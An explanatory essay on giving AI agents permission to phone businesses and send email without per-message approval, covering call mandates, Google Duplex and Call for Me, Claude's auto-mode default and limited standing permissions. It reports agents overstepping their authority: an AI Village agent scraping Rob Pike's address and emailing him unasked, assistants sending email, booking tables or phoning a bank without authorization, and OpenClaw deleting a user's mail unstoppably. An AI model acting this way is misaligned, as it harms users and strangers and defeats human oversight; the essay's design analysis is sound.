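Users can't approve each sentence fast enough to keep up with a live conversation. Even with the quickest approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, a typical decision took about 16 seconds. If an agent spoke 20 times during a call and the user approved each reply at that speed, the person on the other end would wait in silence for more than five minutes in total.

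The user therefore has to give permission before the call, and the agent can interrupt her if something comes up that her instructions don't cover. This permission is a call mandate, a set of instructions and limits for one call. Like a standing permission, it covers words that nobody has reviewed, but it expires when the call ends.

### The parts of a call mandate

Suppose the project manager's supplier meeting, now on Thursday at three, clashes with a car service. She asks her agent to phone the garage and move the booking:

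| Part of the mandate | Her instructions |
|---|---|
| Whom to call | The garage, at the number on her booking confirmation |
| Purpose | Move Thursday's service to another day |
| Facts it may disclose | Her name, the booking number and the model of the car |
| Offers it may accept | The same service on a weekday before ten, within two weeks |
| Limits on price and time | Up to $20 in extra charges and ten minutes on the phone |
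| When to consult her | Any other slot or a higher charge, with a wait of up to a minute |
| When to hang up | Wrong business, a demand for card details, or an objection to talking to an AI |

The user has to specify what a price limit covers. If the service costs $180 and she limits the total to $250, the agent can accept a $45 fee without asking her. If she instead limits extra charges to $20, the agent has to ask her before accepting that fee.

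A list of facts the agent may disclose is safer than a list of facts it must withhold, because the user can't predict everything a receptionist might ask. If the receptionist asks why the user is moving the booking, the agent should decline to answer, since the reason involves a supplier.

Software can enforce some of these limits. It can block calls to any number but the approved one, end the call after ten minutes and keep her card details from the model. But it can't easily enforce the limits on offers, because the agent can commit her just by saying yes, without making a tool call. Those limits depend mostly on the model following instructions, as do confirmations that a model is trained to ask for.

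### An unexpected fee

The call to the garage might go like this:

1. The agent introduces itself as an AI calling for the project manager and gives the booking number.
2. The receptionist offers Monday at nine, which the mandate allows, but adds that changes at short notice cost $45.
3. The agent explains that it has to check the charge and asks the receptionist to hold for a minute. It hasn't accepted anything or given up the Thursday booking.
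4. The project manager's phone shows "Monday at nine, $45 extra", with buttons to accept, keep Thursday or take over the call.
5. If she accepts, the agent repeats the day, time and charge to the receptionist, and agrees once the receptionist has confirmed them.
6. If she doesn't answer within a minute, the agent asks whether the garage can keep the Monday slot free until the afternoon. It leaves the Thursday booking in place, ends the call and reports back.

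Moving a booking means cancelling one and making another. If the agent cancels the Thursday booking before it hears about the fee, she could end up with no booking. The receptionist might also mention the fee only after making the change, so the agent should ask about charges before it accepts a slot.

The agent also has to be careful with ambiguous words. If it says "okay" to show that it has heard the price, the receptionist may take that as agreement. Leviathan and Matias give a similar example from restaurant bookings, where "Ok for 4" can mean four o'clock or four people. Repeating the terms in step 5 works like a voice assistant's read-back, except that the business checks them.

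### Reaching the user in time

Consulting the user works only if she answers while the business is still willing to wait. The model for undo windows gives a rough estimate of how likely that is. If she takes ten minutes on average to look at her phone, she has about a 10% chance of answering within a one-minute hold (1 − *e*^(−0.1)). If she knows the call is happening and takes 15 seconds on average, the chance is 98%.

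The agent should call when the user is available, or at least ask her when that will be. Call4me, a calling service for AI assistants, lets users schedule calls up to 60 days ahead, according to Foroudian's *Call4me automates outbound phone calls*. A user who schedules a call that far ahead may be in a meeting when the agent's question arrives, and her instructions may be two months old. The agent then needs a safe default, such as keeping the existing booking.

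Even a user who answers has to decide quickly. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision with the most effective interface took 33 seconds, more than half of a one-minute hold. She may also agree to the $45 because somebody is waiting. "Call back later" would be a useful fourth button.

### Google Duplex and its human operators

Duplex had narrow mandates because it could do very little. Google trained it for "closed domains", subjects limited enough for the engineers to explore thoroughly. It started with reserving restaurant tables, booking hair appointments and asking about holiday opening hours.

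The user made a request to Google Assistant, and Duplex made the call without her involvement. When Duplex detected that it couldn't complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complicated appointment, it alerted a human operator, who could finish it. Operators also monitored its calls live while it was learning a new kind of task, and could correct its behavior during the call.

These operators could rescue a confused conversation. But they worked for Google and wouldn't have known whether a particular user would pay a $45 fee, so their help was no substitute for asking her.

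Leviathan and Matias reported that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human help. A year later, Google told The New York Times that people placed about a quarter of the calls and stepped in on about 15% of those Duplex started, so a person took part in roughly 36% of calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15).

### Google's later calling features

In July 2025 Google Search began calling local businesses to ask about prices and availability. According to Google's help page, the user searches for a service such as a pet groomer, fills in a form and taps "Submit". Google then calls several nearby businesses, shares the details, which may include her name, and emails her the quotes after about 30 minutes. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI* explains that Google selects the businesses by their local search ranking, so the user doesn't choose which ones to call.

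Google doesn't make a booking in these calls, so the mandate needs no rules about which offers to accept. The user can think about an unexpected fee for as long as she likes, but she has to contact the business herself to book. Google (2025) later added calls that check whether a shop has a product in stock. The user answers a few questions about the product before the call and gets a summary by text or email afterward.

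Google's Call for Me, launched in September 2026, can make commitments on the user's behalf. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives examples such as rescheduling an appointment or adding a pizza to an order. According to Google's instructions, as described in *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait* (Blake, 2026), Gemini shows the user the task, the phone number and the information it will share before the call, and the user must tap "Call for me".

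That screen covers the first three parts of the mandate. Google suggests adding dates, preferences and alternatives to the request, but not a price limit, so the user has to think of that herself.

During the call, the user can listen, read a live transcript or tap "Take over". If she takes over, Gemini tells the business that she is joining. Afterwards she gets a summary, and her call history has the full transcript and recording. This gives her more control than Duplex did, but she saves little time if she listens to every call.

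Google forbids Gemini to complete financial transactions or share health information on these calls. It is unclear whether agreeing to a $45 fee that the garage will add to the bill counts as a transaction. The ban on health information could also stop Gemini from rescheduling a medical appointment if the clinic asks the reason for the visit.

In November 2026 Google extended calling beyond Pixel phones. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) gives an example from Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, who asked Gemini to book a car service at one of the two nearest dealerships. Gemini called both at once and had a booking in under five minutes.

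Simultaneous calls need a shared mandate. If each call can accept a slot independently, the user may end up with two bookings and two cancellation fees. She would also find it hard to follow two live transcripts. Gemini is designed to ask before critical steps such as clicking "Buy", but a spoken agreement involves no click that the software can delay until the user approves.

### General calling agents

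Some newer services will call about almost any errand. AI Rudder, a company that runs automated calls, launched CALL-E in November 2026 for assistants such as ChatGPT and Muse. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026), which carries the company's press release, the user approves the exact plan before every call and later gets proof of what the business agreed to. The proof matters because an agent's summary could report a booking the business never made.

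According to *Hai AI phone call assistant* (Foroudian, 2026), Hai Call, which is still in testing, also shows the user a plan and dials only after she approves it. It tells the business that it is an AI and sends the user a full report.

| System | What the user settles beforehand | Can she listen or step in? | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Duplex (2018) | A request to Google Assistant | No, but a Google operator can | The launch post mentions none |
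| Price checks in Google Search (2025) | A form describing the service | The help page mentions no way to | Quotes by email |
| Call for Me (2026) | The task, the number and the facts to share | Yes, both | Summary, transcript and recording |
| Call4me (2026) | A brief for the call | She chooses when to intervene | Transcript and recording |

A user may also care who is speaking for her. Siegler's *Meta Muse is People* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Meta had human contractors quietly handle some calls placed through Muse. Businesses had been hanging up when they realised they were talking to an AI, according to TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* (2026), and Meta dropped the use of contractors partly over privacy concerns. A user who lets software mention her insurance claim on a call hasn't necessarily agreed to tell a contractor about it.

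### Missing measurements

None of these companies appears to have published how often its calling agent stays within the user's instructions. AI Rudder cites a good result on TurnBench, a test of how voice systems handle interruptions. Its model rarely mistakes a "yeah" for an attempt to interrupt. That should prevent some misunderstandings, but it doesn't show whether the agent would accept a fee the user had forbidden.

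The closest evidence comes from tests of text agents by Zhang and colleagues and by Tannenbaum, in which some agents exceeded their limits. Voice agents could do worse, because they may mishear a price and have less time to reason about it.

A company could measure this by having testers play the receptionist and, in each call, add a fee, offer the wrong day or ask for a fact outside the mandate. It would have to count both how often the agent gave in and how often it consulted the user needlessly.

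### Legal conditions

Before authorizing a call, the user or the company running the agent needs to determine whether the recipient must consent to an AI voice. In February 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. With some exceptions, the act requires prior consent before an artificial voice calls a mobile phone or a home line. The act can apply to a single call, and the recipient can sue for $500 or more.

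A garage's landline generally falls outside that consent rule, but many small businesses answer on a mobile phone. The question of consent arises more directly with calls to friends. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Grok Bot calls only individuals who have consented, and that Google is exploring similar calls to friends and family.

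In August 2024 the FCC proposed more specific rules for AI calls, including disclosure. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the act in civil lawsuits. A court could now read "artificial voice" differently than the FCC did in its ruling, although the term easily covers an AI-generated voice.

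State law can add conditions. California, for example, requires everyone on a confidential call to agree before anyone records it. Gemini announces at the start of a call that it is an AI and is recording. The agent also needs an instruction for what to do if the business objects. Google's calling feature in Search launched in every state except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska, and *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) lists the same exclusions for Gemini's calls. Stricter state rules on automated calls may explain these exclusions.

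### Live text chat allows a pause

If the project manager's agent contacted the garage by text chat instead, it could write that it needed to check the fee and then wait. If she still took an average of ten minutes to look at her phone, she would have a 39% chance of answering within five minutes, compared with 10% during a one-minute hold. Many businesses would tolerate a five-minute gap in a chat, since their employees often handle several chats at once.

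Software can also hold each chat message before the garage receives it. A standing permission for chat could use send tiers, so that the agent answers routine questions freely but the software holds any message containing a price, a new date or a personal detail. An automated check would have several seconds to compare "We accept the $45 charge" with her $20 limit.

A phone agent that writes its reply as text before speaking it could use a similar check, but the check would have to finish almost at once. If the check flagged a problem after the agent had said "Yes, that's fine", the software could cut the agent off but couldn't take back the agreement.

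A standing permission for chat has a different weakness, because it may last for months and cover many conversations. An agent allowed to accept $20 in extra charges could agree to pay that much to each of 30 businesses. The user should therefore limit the total as well as the amount per conversation, and set an expiry date, since the permission doesn't expire automatically as a call mandate does.

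## Demand for sending without approval

Call mandates and standing permissions both take some work to set up. Many users would rather skip that and let the agent send, and in 2026 Anthropic changed its default settings in their favour. When Claude's Gmail connector gained the ability to send in August, the default was to require the user's approval. In late October, Anthropic began starting many subscribers' new sessions in a mode where an automated check replaces that approval.

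### How Claude's default changed

Claude became able to send emails in Gmail on August 18, 2026. Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that paying users could have Claude answer an email "sight-unseen". This was not the default, and Anthropic's support page said at the time that Claude would normally ask before each send, reply or forward.

Anthropic has since limited that promise to sessions "outside Auto mode". On October 22, it announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. As a result, Claude may now send an email without asking a Pro subscriber who has never changed the settings.

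Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) list several of the earlier steps:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Claude in Chrome can carry out a whole plan after the user approves it once |
| March 24, 2026 | Auto mode appears in Claude Code as a preview on the Team plan |
| July 7 | Claude can send Outlook email if an organisation's administrators allow it |
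| July 10 | All Claude Code users can choose auto mode |
| August 14 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team |
| August 18 | Claude can send Gmail messages and asks first by default |
| Week of October 26 | Auto mode starts to become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans |

Enterprise customers are an exception, since Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. Organisations can also keep requiring approval. When Claude Code switched its default in August, people who had pinned a different mode kept it.

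The October change applied to every kind of action, so someone who welcomed it because Claude kept interrupting work on a spreadsheet may not have realised that it also covered email.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

The main competitors still generally ask before sending. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer the last one, though a user may be able to choose it for a particular app or account. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review, so under "Allow low-risk actions" ChatGPT may ask before sending an email or refuse to send it.

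Some approval cards also have an "Always allow" button. OpenAI offers it only for certain personal accounts, not in company-managed workspaces.

How much of an email the user sees before approving it depends on the product. In June, a TechRadar reviewer using ChatGPT clicked "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow", according to *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, shows the full text in the approval dialog, according to Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works*. Cowork adds a risk level for medium-risk and high-risk actions, but its "Send" button opens a menu with an option not to ask again.

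Gemini couldn't send an email when the same TechRadar reviewer asked it to. Google now lists sending emails among the tasks users can give Gemini. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark*, its always-on agent Spark is designed to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails.

### What users do and what they say

Claude Code users were turning off approval requests long before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, 62% had either run the agent with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

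The 62% includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once, so it is weak evidence of how most people work day to day. The 25% is better evidence of habit, though a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

Users' permission rules suggest the same preference. 49.5% of active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules covered any command that starts a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

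None of this shows that people want agents to send email for them without showing it to them first. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and some run agents on machines where little can go wrong, but neither protection applies to an email sent to a client.

People say they are more cautious about email. TechRadar's report on the Gmail launch, *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, describes users as divided, although both replies it quotes are critical. One user joked that "the hard part is the apology email it sends next". Another feared that Claude would reveal costs or another client's intellectual property. People who reply to a company's post on X are not a representative sample.

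No published survey seems to have asked the general public whether an agent should send their email without approval. The closest evidence comes from the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues, who were cautious, and from Yan's participants, who usually chose "ask" in their own rules. Neither result shows what people want after months of approving an agent's emails, and Claude Code's users may well have been just as cautious when they started.

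In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (January 2026) argued that the demand for unrestricted personal assistants is real, and expected people to keep taking larger risks until something terrible happened. That would also explain why settings become looser over time, since each week without an accident makes the next approval request look less necessary, even if the risk hasn't changed.

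### The case for removing approval

A user who takes 30 seconds to approve each of 50 emails a day spends 25 minutes on approvals. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more proposed code changes than others. But these users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive.

Some work also can't wait for approval. Anthropic complained in March that frequent requests prevent a user from starting a large task and walking away. The problem is worse for tasks that start on their own. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that a new Gmail message can trigger a task, and the message may arrive at any hour. If a driver writes at five in the morning to ask which gate to use, an approval card that the project manager sees at eight comes too late. Although an unapproved reply might name the wrong gate, the driver might turn back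 if no one answers.

The strongest argument for automated checks is that people who find approval requests unbearable are otherwise likely to work without any check. Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *b* be the share of bad actions that go ahead without review because the user has turned approval off, and *c* the catch rate for the rest. Manual approval then stops a share (1 − *b*)*c* of bad actions. An automated check that stops a share *a* does better if

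*a* > (1 − *b*)*c*.

If *b* is 25%, manual approval can stop at most 75% of bad actions, even with perfect reviewers. Anthropic's check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in its tester study. The comparison is rough because the 25% is a share of sessions rather than actions, but it makes a good case for auto mode in coding.

The result for email is much less clear, because the check in the earlier example stopped only 33% of bad emails. With the same *b*, manual approval would be better if people caught more than 44% of the errors they saw (0.33 ÷ 0.75). The physicians in the MedStar simulation caught less than that, while Yan's participants caught more.

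### The case for keeping it

When an agent sends an email that can't be taken back, the user is usually responsible for it. Microsoft tells people who use Cowork with a personal account that they are responsible for what Copilot does for them. Vogel (2026), who heads EqualAI, which promotes AI governance, notes in *EqualAI CEO* that California law no longer lets companies escape civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Without approval, the user therefore loses the chance to prevent a mistake but still faces the consequences.

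Weak review may also be a reason to improve the review process. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people caught more violations when the screen gave them better information. A company that concludes from Anthropic's tester study that people can't review emails hasn't first given them a decent screen and fewer requests. An email can also go through both a person and a check.

A different objection would hold even if the check never made a mistake. Willison argues that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, by the industry site emailexpert, takes a similar view, calling email sent without a human-level decision "almost certainly spam".

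But it is unclear how specific the decision has to be. A sales manager who approves a campaign has decided to contact 500 people without thinking about any one of them. Recipients may see little difference between that campaign and one an agent started by itself.

Recipients' reactions vary. Willison (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying that when employees connect ChatGPT to Slack, their colleagues "really don't like" being asked for help by a coworker's ChatGPT, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. Brockman has a strong commercial reason to report the opposite, which makes the remark more credible, but it is one executive's impression of one company.

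DB Pro, a small software maker, was kinder about a cold email from a self-declared AI marketing agent. The agent asked why the product was discounted when customers were praising it. DB Pro found the premise somewhat unfair but thought the email was decent.

### Outreach that nobody had approved

The best-documented case began with a friendly goal. On Christmas Day 2025, Sage, the non-profit that runs AI Village, told its agents to "do random acts of kindness". One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the events from the project's logs:

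1. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's contact details.
2. It opened Gmail in a browser and filled in the address, the subject and six paragraphs of thanks. This took several attempts because its sessions kept ending early.
3. It clicked "Send", about six minutes after first reporting that it had found the address.
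4. It confirmed that the number of emails in its "Sent" folder had risen from 58 to 59.

The agent verified that the email had gone out, but the steps Willison reconstructed include no check on whether Pike would want it. Pike was furious. The agent had already thanked two other well-known programmers that morning. Another agent, running on GPT-5.2, wrote to an educational charity.

Sage responded by changing the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, conceded that Sage should probably have done this earlier, when the agents were writing to charities about their benefits tool.

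Blocking an agent's send tool protects people only if the agent has no other way to send. Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the agents' email accounts, but the agents had unrestricted computers and could have used a browser to register for free accounts elsewhere.

Sage later added an approval step. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, agents must now use a tool called "request outreach approval" before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans. The agents submit the recipient and the content, and the staff approve or deny the request. Agents don't need approval to answer someone who wrote to them first, or to contact other AIs.

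If the staff refuse, the software prompts the agent not to go ahead. This appears to be an instruction rather than a block, so it works only if the agent follows it.

The staff approve outreach only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Most approval cards instead lead the user to check whether the message is what they wanted. Pike's email would probably have passed that check, because it had the right address and matched the goal.

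Even with the better question, the staff might have approved the email to Pike in December. Binksmith wrote that people had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. An approver can misjudge a stranger's feelings just as an agent can, though an approver who has seen one angry reply will probably reject the next thank-you note.

Personal assistants have also acted in their users' names without asking. The AI Incident Database's *Katie Jacobs Stanton* records that the investor's assistant, Instinct, sent an innocuous email from her account in August 2026 without checking with her. Vogel describes a more serious case from October, in which a personal agent, without authorization, phoned a bank to file a complaint.

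The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) noted no reported incidents with Claude's Gmail feature. This was limited reassurance, because the feature was only a day old and problems with agents can take a long time to surface. Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists 59 incidents of all kinds since July 2025. Half took at least 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11.

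### A standing permission with limits

A user can remove most approval requests without giving the agent unlimited permission to send messages. ChatGPT already offers a simple form of limited permission for Apple's Messages app. According to iClarified (2026), the user can choose "Always allow sending to this chat" and withdraw the permission later in the settings. The permission covers only one conversation but doesn't restrict the subject. OpenAI warns that this option removes the user's last chance to review a message.

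A safer permission would also limit the purpose, the number of messages and the time. Suppose the project manager needs delivery dates from five suppliers for one order and doesn't want to approve every reminder:

| Part | Her setting | How software can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ask for delivery dates on this order, and accept no changes | A model has to judge each email |
| Audience | Five named addresses, one per email, with no copies | Compare the addresses |
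| Volume cap | One email per supplier a day, 20 in total | Count the emails |
| Expiry | Ten working days | Check the date |
| Stop control | A button on her phone, and an automatic stop after a complaint | Block sending outside the agent |
| Report | The full text of every email at five o'clock | Copy it from the sending log |

The purpose is the hardest part to enforce, because asking for a date and agreeing to one may differ by only a few words, and agents do confuse the two. Vogel mentions an investor who asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. The project manager's software should therefore hold any email that appears to accept something for approval, even if some of those checks turn out to be unnecessary.

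Her audience should be people who already expect to hear from her about the order. For strangers, she could ask Sage's question of whether the messages would be worth the recipients' time. A sales campaign would also need a sample and a staged release before it got any standing permission.

The cap and the report limit the damage together. Suppose the agent puts the wrong order number in every reminder and sends five a day. If she has a one-in-three chance of noticing the mistake in each daily report, the number of wrong emails she can expect is

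5 × (1 + 2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³) ≈ 12.

There is a 30% chance that all 20 will go out, because she would have to miss the mistake in only the first three reports. In the calculation, missing the mistake one day doesn't make her more likely to miss it the next, but someone who overlooks the number on Monday will probably overlook it again on Tuesday. The cap is more dependable because it works even if she never opens a report.

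A stop button has to work without the agent's cooperation. Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone while it was deleting her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every "be proactive" line she could find in its instruction files. The button should cut off the agent's access to the mail account and to any browser it could use to reach another account.

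Software should also refuse to send if any part of the permission is missing or unreadable. iClarified describes a bug that has this effect. When a ChatGPT task has approval prompts turned off, Apple Messages may be unable to display the confirmation it needs, so the message can't go out. This is annoying for the user, but it is better than a bug that sends messages without permission.

### What the limits leave unprotected

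An agent allowed to send without approval can email the wrong order number to all five suppliers before the project manager sees a report, and one supplier may already have changed the delivery. If a single email could do that much harm, she should keep approving those emails one by one.

The permission also doesn't end when her plans change, so the agent may keep asking for dates on an order she has already cancelled. A short expiry helps, but she then has to approve a renewal every few days, and may start doing so without reading the request.

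It also doesn't remove the wait when delays do the most harm. The driver who needs to know at five in the morning which gate to use isn't on the list, and the agent isn't allowed to accept a supplier's offer of half the parts on Monday. It can tell the supplier that it has passed the offer on, but it can't give the answer. Users who want an agent to handle the unexpected will therefore still be tempted to allow everything.

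The suppliers have not agreed to any of this. The automatic stop helps only those who complain, and a supplier who depends on the project manager's business may put up with daily reminders without complaining. She could email the five of them herself beforehand to ask whether they mind hearing from an agent.
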